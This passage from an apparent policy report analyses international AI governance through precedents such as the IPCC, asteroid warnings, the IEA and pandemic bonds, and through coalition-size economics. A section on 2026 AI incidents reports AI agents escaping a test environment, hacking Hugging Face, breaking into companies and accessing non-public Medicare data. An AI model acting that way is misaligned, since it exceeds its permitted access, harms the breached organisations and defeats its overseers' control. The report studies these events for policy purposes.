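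The students also had an easier task than governments in some ways. They had equal budgets and equal stakes, and they trusted the range because the experimenter had set it. Governments usually have to argue about the range first, and a country that profits from the risky activity has a motive to favour the least alarming estimate.

In other ways governments are better placed, because they negotiate for years, can watch what others do, and can change the payoffs. Repetition may help even without penalties. Hurlstone's unwarned groups had a 42% chance of safety over ten rounds, while groups facing wide uncertainty in the single-round game had almost none, but the two games also differed in other ways. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when a threshold stays uncertain, fear of crossing it will not deter free riding, so an agreement needs its own penalties, like the Montreal Protocol's trade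 restrictions.

### Who writes the assessment and who approves it

Governments can narrow their disagreement about how much harm to expect by asking scientists from many countries to assess the evidence together, as they did with ozone. If governments control the assessment's text, they will find it harder to disown later, but they may also weaken it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments the most control. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects the authors from these nominees. The authors write the long chapters, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Approval also gives the summary much of its political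 value, because a government that has accepted every line cannot easily disown the science later. The authors attend the approval session and can resist changes that contradict their chapters. They attach a level of confidence to their main findings, and a government that still disagrees can ask to have its view recorded.

The International AI Safety Report gives governments less control over its text. It grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the independent authors decide what to publish. Australia's representative for the second edition, published in February 2026, was Liming Zhu of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' notice *International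 AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026). The report describes disagreements among experts and makes no specific policy recommendations. This process is faster than line-by-line approval, but governments can praise the report without accepting any of its findings.

Governments decide who sits on the United Nations (UN) scientific panel on AI, but the UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed a list with no more than two members of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.

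Even the appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel were contentious. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Ukraine abstained because the Russian expert had links to state institutions. Newsday reported that American allies voted in favour alongside Russia and China. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

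The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for good evidence about AI may get it too late to act. It also acknowledges large gaps in its own knowledge. For example, AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel could not say how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

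The panel is less open about dissent. A disclaimer states that the findings represent "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point, but does not identify the points in dispute. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also complain that it named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts, and published no declarations of members' interests. One of them sat on the UN advisory body that recommended such a panel, so they do not oppose the whole idea. They also ask whether governments filter the text. The panel's stated control over its own content mostly answers that question, but readers still cannot see how 40 people with different views settled on the wording.

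The two AI reports are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report for the evidence dilemma itself. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two groups that had worked independently.

### An asteroid with agreed warning levels

Astronomers had an advantage when they found asteroid 2024 YR4, because they and governments had already agreed what would count as a warning. A telescope in Chile spotted it in late December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

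Under rules agreed years earlier, the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It issued such a notice about an asteroid on 29 January 2025. A separate group, made up of space agencies, began to consider what a deflection mission might require. Astronomers rated the asteroid 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do.

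The odds of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week. Asteroid warnings usually follow this pattern. Early observations place the object within a long strip of space, and the Earth covers a small part of that strip. Better measurements shorten the strip, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the odds rise for as long as the Earth remains inside. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the odds fall sharply. Astronomers could explain this in advance, which made it easier to raise the alarm without losing credibility when the odds fell.

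Because the levels were already agreed, nobody had to negotiate whether a 1.3% chance of impact was worth mentioning, and extra telescope time followed quickly. But the case did not test the harder question of whether governments would pay for a deflection mission and agree on who should fly it. The danger was also unusually tractable, because orbits obey known physics, teams in different countries can check one another's calculations, and no country benefits from an impact. AI has no comparable measurement that rival governments would all accept.

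### A hidden risk disclosed first to one government

Scientists could discuss the asteroid 2024 YR4 in public because publicity could not make it more dangerous, but some hidden risks get worse when people describe them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two American AI developers, announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there.

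The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They advised moving to those standards quickly, and brought forward the switch for their own systems to the first half of 2027.

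There was a good case for secrecy, since a published method could help attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Managing what the public heard was harder. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion of the preceding week. On Monday Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency urged everyone to speed up their encryption upgrades, while the agency and two other government offices said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A careful reader could reconcile these messages, but even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose.

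People in every country rely on the same encryption, so other governments had a direct interest in the discovery. Two American companies and the US government largely determined what those governments learned and how soon. The National Security Agency also collects foreign intelligence, so other governments might wonder whether it used the flaws before warning them. Nothing in the companies' statement suggests that it did, but other governments could not easily check.

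The UN panel was poorly suited to fill this gap. Its job is to synthesise existing research, so it can do little when the key result is secret. Its mandate also excludes military AI, and a weakness in encryption affects armies as well as banks. A small international group of cryptographers with access to such findings could confirm that a danger is real and publish only an agreed level of severity. The companies and their government would have to trust that group with findings that would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

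### Signs that an assessment body is failing

A country's refusal to take part matters most when that country controls the activity under assessment. The United States voted against the appointment of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which cites estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. Two American scientists still serve on the panel in a personal capacity, so it has not lost American expertise. It would be a worse sign if American officials and companies stopped supplying evidence.

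Another danger is that an assessment body depends on the people it assesses. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warns about AI developers testing their own systems, yet its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is difficult to avoid while developers control access to the most capable models. A good assessment body would explain how it corrects for this reliance and obtain more independent tests over time. If the share of evidence it can check for itself shrinks from one report to the next, its findings deserve less trust, even if its members are distinguished.

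Unanimous reports can also be a warning sign. Forty experts from different disciplines and regions will disagree about a technology that changes every few months, and if their reports never show that disagreement, members may be settling for wording that offends nobody. Slow reporting does similar damage. The UN panel may issue short briefs between its annual reports, and how it responds to the next surprise will be more informative than whether it publishes the annual report on time.

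An international body can fail by producing excellent reports that commit nobody to anything, and this failure is the easiest to miss. Before astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, governments had agreed that a 1% chance of impact would trigger a notice and further work. They have set no equivalent threshold for AI. Until they do, each government can read the same alarming finding and decide for itself that it is too early to act.

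## Using a crisis to build something that lasts

A visible disaster usually ends the argument about whether it is too early to act. For a few months voters are frightened, and governments agree to measures they rejected the year before. Interest then fades when the emergency ends. People in global health call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect. In 1995, WHO's members asked for a revision of its outbreak rules, which then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The work moved slowly until SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Members adopted the revised International Health Regulations in 2005, but then did little to help poorer countries carry them out.

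Some of what governments build in those months still operates decades later, and some disappears within a few years. The table covers five crises and gives the number of months from the event that alarmed governments to the formal agreement.

| Crisis and trigger | Months to agreement | What states created | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | 13 | International Energy Agency (IEA) | 32 members, carrying out its largest ever release of oil stocks |
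| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 | Conventions on notification and on assistance | In force, with a 24-hour emergency centre |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | 2 | G20 leaders' meetings | Continuing, though the United States boycotted the 2025 summit |
| Same | 7 | Financial Stability Board | At work in Basel |
| Ebola in West Africa, March 2014 | 14 | WHO contingency fund | Operating on voluntary donations |
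| Same | 26 to launch, 39 to sale of the bonds | World Bank pandemic bonds | Paid out once, in 2020, then lapsed |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | 52 | Amended International Health Regulations | In force for most members since September 2025 |
| Same | 64 | Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, not in force |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement. Counting from WHO's declaration of an Ebola emergency in August 2014, instead of its first public notice in March, would shorten all three Ebola figures by about five months. The table also leaves out crises that produced no lasting international response. The Montara and Deepwater Horizon oil spills of 2009 and 2010 led to no global treaty on offshore drilling, although Indonesia pressed for one.

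### An agency that waited sixteen years

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. The following February, ministers from thirteen oil-consuming countries met in Washington. According to the IEA's official history, the options under discussion had ranged from a separate new agency to no institution at all, and the final communiqué gave little indication of what would follow. The ministers decided very little, but they did set up a coordinating group to develop a programme. France stayed out, others joined, and seventeen countries worked in Brussels from March to November. They produced a draft treaty and a draft decision to place the new agency inside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries.

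The second draft was risky, because OECD decisions needed unanimity and France could have blocked it. The negotiators did not know until shortly before the vote whether it would pass. France abstained, along with Finland and Greece, and joined the agency only in 1992. The founders also let the agency take most decisions by weighted majority vote, which the OECD had never used, so a single reluctant member could no longer block them.

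The agency then organised no joint release of oil stocks for sixteen years, until the Gulf War in January 1991. It took on other work in the meantime. It has published a monthly report on the oil market since 1983 and now collects energy data from more than 180 countries, according to the IEA's summary of its history. Its members released stocks again after hurricanes in 2005, during the Libyan crisis in 2011, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

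The biggest test came in 2026, with a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship much of their oil. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. By mid-October they had released about 330 million and expected to exceed the original pledge, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that they still held roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks. Nobody can say exactly how much worse the shortage would have been without the release, and in October markets were still tight enough for the agency's board to speed up the remainder. Even so, the release showed that an institution founded in 1974 could still get its members to supply a great deal of oil half a century later.

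### Why two agreements came so quickly

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how to request and offer help.

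Government experts drafted both in about four weeks that summer. They could work so fast because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects, in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make much of that guidance binding.

The financial reforms of 2008 and 2009 also built on existing institutions. Finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, had met since 1999. Two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the group's presidents and prime ministers began meeting in the same format. In April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum, which dated from the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader role. The board monitors weaknesses in the financial system and coordinates rules for banks.

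These agreements were easy to reach partly because they required less of countries. A country decides for itself whether a radiation leak could matter abroad, and the Financial Stability Board's standards are not legally binding. These modest terms may explain both why the agreements were reached quickly and why they have lasted.

### Five years to a Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl, but governments took more than five years to agree on a treaty. They competed at first, with rich countries banning exports of medical supplies and the UN Security Council taking months to pass a resolution on the disease, as Welsh recounts. In May 2021 an independent panel published plans for reform, and WHO's members then scheduled a special session for November to discuss whether to negotiate a treaty. At that session they agreed to start negotiations, with a deadline of May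 2024.

Negotiators missed the deadline. They disagreed mainly over what countries should get in return for sharing samples of new pathogens. Developing countries also wanted firmer promises on technology transfer than countries with large drug industries would give. Meanwhile the pandemic faded, and opponents claimed the treaty would let WHO order lockdowns. The final text states that it gives WHO no such power. Negotiators settled the text in April 2025, after the United States had announced it was leaving WHO. A committee of member states approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025.

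The agreement does not bind any country yet, though WHO calls it legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on pathogen sharing, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The target for the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). By then, more than seven years will have passed since the emergency began.

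Participants disagree about whether the delay matters. In September 2026, one of the agreement's architects warned of lost momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That same month, a few delegations thought the stakes were too high to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A careful text could well be worth another year, but unless there is another pandemic, negotiators will have to finish it without the fear that started the negotiation.

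The amended International Health Regulations are a useful comparison because the same states negotiated them after the same disaster. Members adopted the amendments in June 2024, a year before the Pandemic Agreement, and most have been bound by them since September 2025. The amendments introduced a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. Negotiators had an existing text to work from. The amendments also bind every member except those that object in time, as the United States did, so parliaments cannot delay them by failing to act. The Pandemic Agreement binds only the governments that join it.

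### Why the pandemic bonds paid late

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and money reached the region slowly. WHO's members responded by creating a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, from which WHO staff can release a first payment within a day. In 2017 the World Bank set up a form of insurance by selling $320 million of bonds and arranging another $105 million of cover through related contracts. Investors received high interest, which donor governments helped to pay. If a large outbreak met preset conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and poor countries would receive it.

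Investors would accept only bonds that paid out under conditions that would seldom be met and that an outside firm could check from published figures, not whenever an official thought an outbreak looked serious. For Ebola, these conditions included at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed about 2,300 people, but only a handful died across the border in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. Officials did release money from a smaller pot of donors' cash, which they could use at their discretion.

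For a coronavirus, the contract required twelve weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, so COVID-19 could not trigger a payment before late March 2020. The disease also had to be spreading fast enough in poorer countries to meet a statistical test. The firm doing the calculation did not confirm this until 17 April, eleven weeks after WHO had declared an international emergency. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, or some $3 million each. The bonds expired that summer, and the World Bank dropped its plan for a second issue.

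The contract worked as written. The waiting period spared investors from paying for outbreaks that soon died out, but it also removed most of the value of early funding, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks.

### What the survivors have in common

The International Energy Agency, the Chernobyl conventions and the Financial Stability Board all rely on permanent staff, although the conventions use the IAEA's. These staff have useful work to do between crises. The IAEA runs regular exercises in which countries practise reporting an accident, and the Financial Stability Board publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Funding does not depend on an emergency either. Members pay for the International Energy Agency every year, and the IAEA has a regular budget. The Bank for International Settlements, which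 serves central banks, covers most of the Financial Stability Board's costs.

The G20 leaders' meetings have none of these advantages. They have no staff or budget, and the country holding the chair organises them. They have nonetheless continued since 2008, probably because leaders find it useful to meet and awkward to be absent, but few later summits agreed on anything as substantial as the first three did. WHO's contingency fund also fits the pattern only partly. Its money is voluntary and goes only to emergencies, and in its early years it held far less than its target. But small outbreaks happen all the time, so the fund has regular work even when the public does not notice them.

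The pandemic bonds had World Bank staff behind them and several years of secure finance, but they had no routine use, because the investors' money sat untouched until the conditions were met. Of the three features, regular work therefore most clearly separates the survivors from the failure. Most of the survivors had a host organisation, but having one is not enough.

Eight institutions are too few to show that routine work helps an institution last, and institutions may partly develop routines because they have lasted. The International Energy Agency was nine years old when it began its monthly oil report, so its survival may have made the routine possible. But its founders planned from the start for continuing work on data, conservation and research, which gave the staff something to build on.

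### Built for the last disaster

Institutions created in a crisis tend to fit that crisis, and critics can find examples in nearly every row of the table. The 1974 energy treaty centred on a scheme for sharing oil among members if supplies fell by 7%, which suited an embargo. In 1979 the revolution in Iran cut supplies by less than that, but panic buying did much of the damage and prices more than doubled. Members did not use the scheme then and have never used it since. Keohane, who examines the episode in *After Hegemony*, counts it as a failure for the agency.

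The Financial Stability Board concentrated on giant banks after 2008. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was too small for the board's list of globally important banks, failed within days and set off a wider panic. The nuclear conventions have a similar gap. A convention written after Chernobyl does little about a leak that a government can plausibly call insignificant. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country reported one. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so perhaps no country had a duty to report.

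A second criticism is that a new institution may treat the wrong cause. IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* (2004) attributes the importers' vulnerability in 1973 less to weak institutions than to their "essentially optimistic and passive" oil policies in the years before. An agency could not have helped governments that refused to store oil. The founders acted on this point by requiring members to maintain emergency reserves.

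The critics are mostly right about first designs, but a body that survives its first mistake can correct it. In 1984 the energy agency's members agreed to release stocks together in smaller disruptions, without waiting for a 7% loss, and every joint release since has followed that approach. The World Bank could not simply rewrite the conditions of the pandemic bonds after the 2018 Ebola outbreak exposed the flaw, because investors held a contract with fixed terms. The power to revise rules by majority vote may therefore be more useful in a founding text than an accurate guess about the next emergency.

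### What governments can prepare in a quiet year

The nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 are the best argument for writing drafts before anyone wants them. They required few resources and changed little at the time, but because they existed, a negotiation that would likely have taken years took weeks. The pandemic negotiators had no comparable draft on the question that divided them most. A draft cannot resolve such a conflict, but it can show where the conflict lies, so ministers can spend the months of public attention on that point alone.

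Governments can also set up a reporting system before an incident occurs. This requires little more than named officials in each country, a telephone line that someone answers at night, and an agreed form. Regular drills matter as much as the equipment, since people change jobs and phone numbers go out of date.

Agreed triggers are harder to get right. The bonds show the danger of making too much depend on one condition. If a trigger commits hundreds of millions of dollars, whoever stands to lose the money will insist on strict proof, which takes time. A trigger that only obliges states to meet or share what they know can be much more sensitive, because a false alarm takes up only an afternoon. The 1% rule for asteroids works this way. Larger decisions can then wait for better evidence without delaying the first response.

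### The AI incidents of 2026

In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the notice went to a general public inbox. It also describes how OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google said nothing publicly about the break-ins for almost two months, until a newspaper asked.

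Like Sweden in 1986, Australia had no guaranteed way of learning about a problem that the people responsible knew about first. The harm was far smaller in Australia's case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data and that there was no evidence of harm, though he called the breach unacceptable. His government used the breach to strengthen the case for international safeguards.

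On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and entering real systems without permission. The signatories ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China took part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). The two countries agreed that month to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*), but their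 summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The European Union and some American states had binding reporting rules before the incidents, but these rules apply to companies, not to relations between governments. They also had the same problem as the pandemic bonds. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours from the start of 2027, using essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers can argue that the Act's definition does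 not cover it. Cybersecurity breaches count under the European Commission's guidance, but that guidance is not binding.

The incidents have produced a statement and a promised telephone line, but nothing between states that matches the 1986 conventions. It is still early, and the Washington energy conference of February 1974 also ended with cautious words, nine months before a treaty followed. But the ministers in Washington set up a group to develop a programme, and experts were drafting the conventions within three months of Chernobyl, whereas the September statement on AI named no drafters and set no deadline.

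## Choosing the members

Neither the United States nor China joined the September statement on frontier AI. The founders of a joint institution have to decide early whether such absences matter. A few states with the right technology can act quickly, and they may be enough for a best-shot good such as safety research. A club of like-minded governments brings more money and a bigger market, and it can go ahead without a reluctant ally, as the oil importers did without France in 1974. Inviting everyone brings in the weakest links and makes the result harder to dismiss as one bloc's project, but it gives every government a chance to delay decisions.

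Size also affects whether members stay, and the economics of this is surprisingly discouraging.

### How many countries will stay in

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how large an agreement can be when no authority can enforce it. The simplest version of his model has N identical countries, each of which chooses whether to contribute to a global public good. Contributing costs a country c and gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit b. Because c is larger than b but smaller than bN, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

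Countries first choose whether to join an agreement. Those that join then decide together whether to contribute, and Barrett generously assumes that they always keep their word. Outsiders never contribute. If k members all contribute, each ends up with bk − c, and if they do not, each gets nothing. They therefore contribute only if

bk ≥ c.

The stable group is the smallest k that meets this condition. If one member leaves a group of that size, the others no longer gain by contributing, so they stop and the country that left loses the whole benefit. In a larger group, the others will continue contributing after a member leaves. The departing member saves c and loses only b, so members leave until the group shrinks to the smallest k.

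Suppose there are 100 countries, contributing costs a country c = 1, and each contribution gives every country a benefit of b = 0.3. Three members would get back only 0.9 each, but four would get back 1.2 each, so four countries contribute. The world gains 4 × (100 × 0.3 − 1) = 116, out of a possible 2,900 if all 100 contributed. Each member gains 0.2 after its costs, while each of the 96 outsiders gains 1.2 without contributing.

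If b is 0.0127, it takes 79 members to cover the cost, so 79 countries contribute. Participation is high, but the total gain would be only 27 even if every country contributed, and the 79 members secure about 21 of it. Almost all of that goes to the outsiders, since each member's net gain is about 0.003.

Barrett concludes that agreements of this kind attract many members when there is little to gain and few when there is a lot. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of success. In the example, the treaty with four members does more than five times as much good as the one with 79.

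He also concludes that free riding is a bigger obstacle than cheating. The worst that members can do to a country that cheats or leaves is to stop cooperating, so a threat strong enough to keep a country in the agreement is also strong enough to make it comply. Assuming that members always keep their promises therefore makes no difference to how many join.

The order in which countries decide also matters. If they announce their choices one after another, the first ones stay out because they know the last few will have to sustain the agreement. In the example with b at 0.3, the first 96 refuse and the last four join. An early, emphatic refusal may therefore be partly a bargaining tactic, although the government may also dislike the agreement.

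The ozone treaty seems to be an exception, since nearly every country has joined it. Barrett replies that industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning the chemicals that each would have done so alone, so cooperation had little to add. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to nonmembers, which the treaty addressed with payments and trade restrictions.

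The model's main weakness for AI is that it treats all countries as identical. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Restraint at the frontier depends far more on which countries join than on how many do.

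### When a large group can hold

In the usual models, countries choose how much to contribute, and the results are just as gloomy. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents a well-known version in which the cost of each further cut in pollution rises at a steady rate, and the stable group has exactly three members no matter how many countries there are.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, argue that the pessimism depends on that assumption about costs. Countries often choose between technologies, so their costs rise in steps. With the right steps, a stable group can be any size. In their example, countries that burn coal could switch to gas or solar power.

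Suppose, for illustration, that a full cut in one country's emissions is worth 1 to each of ten countries. Switching to gas achieves half a cut and costs a country 0.6, while switching to solar achieves a full cut and costs 5.3. No country would make either switch alone. If all ten join an agreement, they choose solar and each gains 10 − 5.3 = 4.7. If one leaves, the other nine do better with gas than with solar, so they choose gas. The country that left pays nothing and benefits from nine half cuts, worth 4.5. This is less than the 4.7 it would get by staying, so all ten stay and achieve the largest possible gain.

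The threat works because the other nine members would prefer gas to solar once the tenth has left, so they would abandon the effort out of self-interest rather than to punish the defector.

This result is fragile. If solar costs 5.55 instead of 5.3, a member gets only 4.45 by staying and would rather leave. An agreement in which only two of the ten countries switch to gas is also stable, so countries may not reach the better outcome. Karp and Simon acknowledge that large agreements may depend sensitively on the exact costs, which negotiators will rarely know. Still, their reply undermines any claim that big, ambitious agreements are impossible without penalties. It also suggests a treaty with two levels of commitment, in which the higher level applies only while enough countries take part.

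### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Another way to enlarge the group is to make staying out expensive. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus analysed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations all, some or none of the countries joined, depending on the levels of the tax and the tariff. In the best case every country joins, so the members never have to impose the tariff.

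Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object to his assumption that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate. A country that faces a tariff usually gains by imposing one of its own, so this promise is hard to believe. When their model allows retaliation, the threat of tariffs either fails completely or leaves two stable outcomes, in which either every country joins or none does. In the second case, a country benefits from joining only if more than half of the others join, so each government has reason to wait for the others.

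The test involved 400 students at two German universities, playing in groups of five. A player gained 3 tokens a round by refusing to contribute to the public good. Free trade with each of the other four players was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 token in others, so a player who lost all of that trade always lost more than free riding gained. The groups played five rounds with trade guaranteed. They then voted four times on whether to link trade to contributions, playing five more rounds after each vote.

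In half the groups, one vote was enough to impose the link, and everyone remained free to contribute or not. In the other half, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest, which meant three of the five when trade was worth 3 tokens and four when it was worth 1. Those who had voted for the link then had to contribute.

| Value of trade with each partner | Who could impose the link | Groups linked after first vote | Groups that ever linked | Share of players contributing in last five rounds, linked groups |
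|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | Any one player | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 94% |
| 3 tokens | Three players, who then had to contribute | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 99% |
| 1 token | Any one player | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 72% |
| 1 token | Four players, who then had to contribute | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 100% |

Without the link, average contributions never rose above 46%. When one player could impose it, groups tried it sooner but failed more often, and fewer than half coordinated successfully when trade was worth only 1 token. After these failures, groups kept failing or gave up on the link in 15 of 18 cases. Waiting for enough committed players took longer but almost always worked once a group tried it.

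In two further versions, with another 200 students, groups also needed a majority, but those who voted for the link did not have to contribute. These groups did no better than groups in which one player could decide, so the commitment to contribute seems to have mattered more than the vote.

As with the threshold experiments, the percentages will not carry over to governments, but the design lesson probably will. A club that intends to penalise outsiders should impose penalties only after enough countries have committed. A government that starts alone may provoke a trade war without securing the public good.

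An AI agreement could use access to advanced chips, rather than trade in general, as the incentive to join. Few countries make these chips, so an outsider cannot easily retaliate in kind, although it may control minerals that chipmakers need. But an excluded country has a strong reason to develop its own chips, and the threat of exclusion would weaken as the country succeeded.

### Who belongs to the AI bodies

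By December 2026 governments had set up or proposed at least seven arrangements for cooperating on AI, with very different memberships.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 163 countries at its first meeting | About 30 UN members; the United States sent only working-level officials |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, by China's count | The United States |
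| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with the European Union | China and nearly all developing countries |
| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | China, Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members in 2024 | China |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Everyone else |
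| Manchester Compact | Britain has proposed it | No members yet |

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe the meeting as a gathering of all 193 UN members, but the co-chairs' summary counted delegations from 163, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A White House adviser spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. This was more engagement than in September 2025, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the US position greatly reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance, because global rules are hard to make without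 the country that leads the technology.

Broad membership also affects the agenda. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Building capacity is a reasonable priority for a country with few engineers and little computing power, but it means a universal body may spend most of its effort on access and training. States have also excluded military AI from the dialogue, which so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

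Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, in Shanghai on 16 July. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). When China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The ministry described China as taking the lead in ratifying, so the other members may still have to ratify.

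WAICO is separate from the UN, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Its early work will probably be mostly training and practical projects, which do not need American help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Without the United States as a member, WAICO cannot require American developers to report an incident or let anyone test an unreleased model. Its members could still adopt common standards for the Chinese systems that many of them may use.

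At their summit in Évian, France, in June, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Their talks on AI covered supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to join the summit's discussions. G7 governments have also been discussing access to advanced AI for trusted partners. Such talks can settle what allies share with one another, but a Chinese developer could still offer a similar model to a country that the G7 has turned down.

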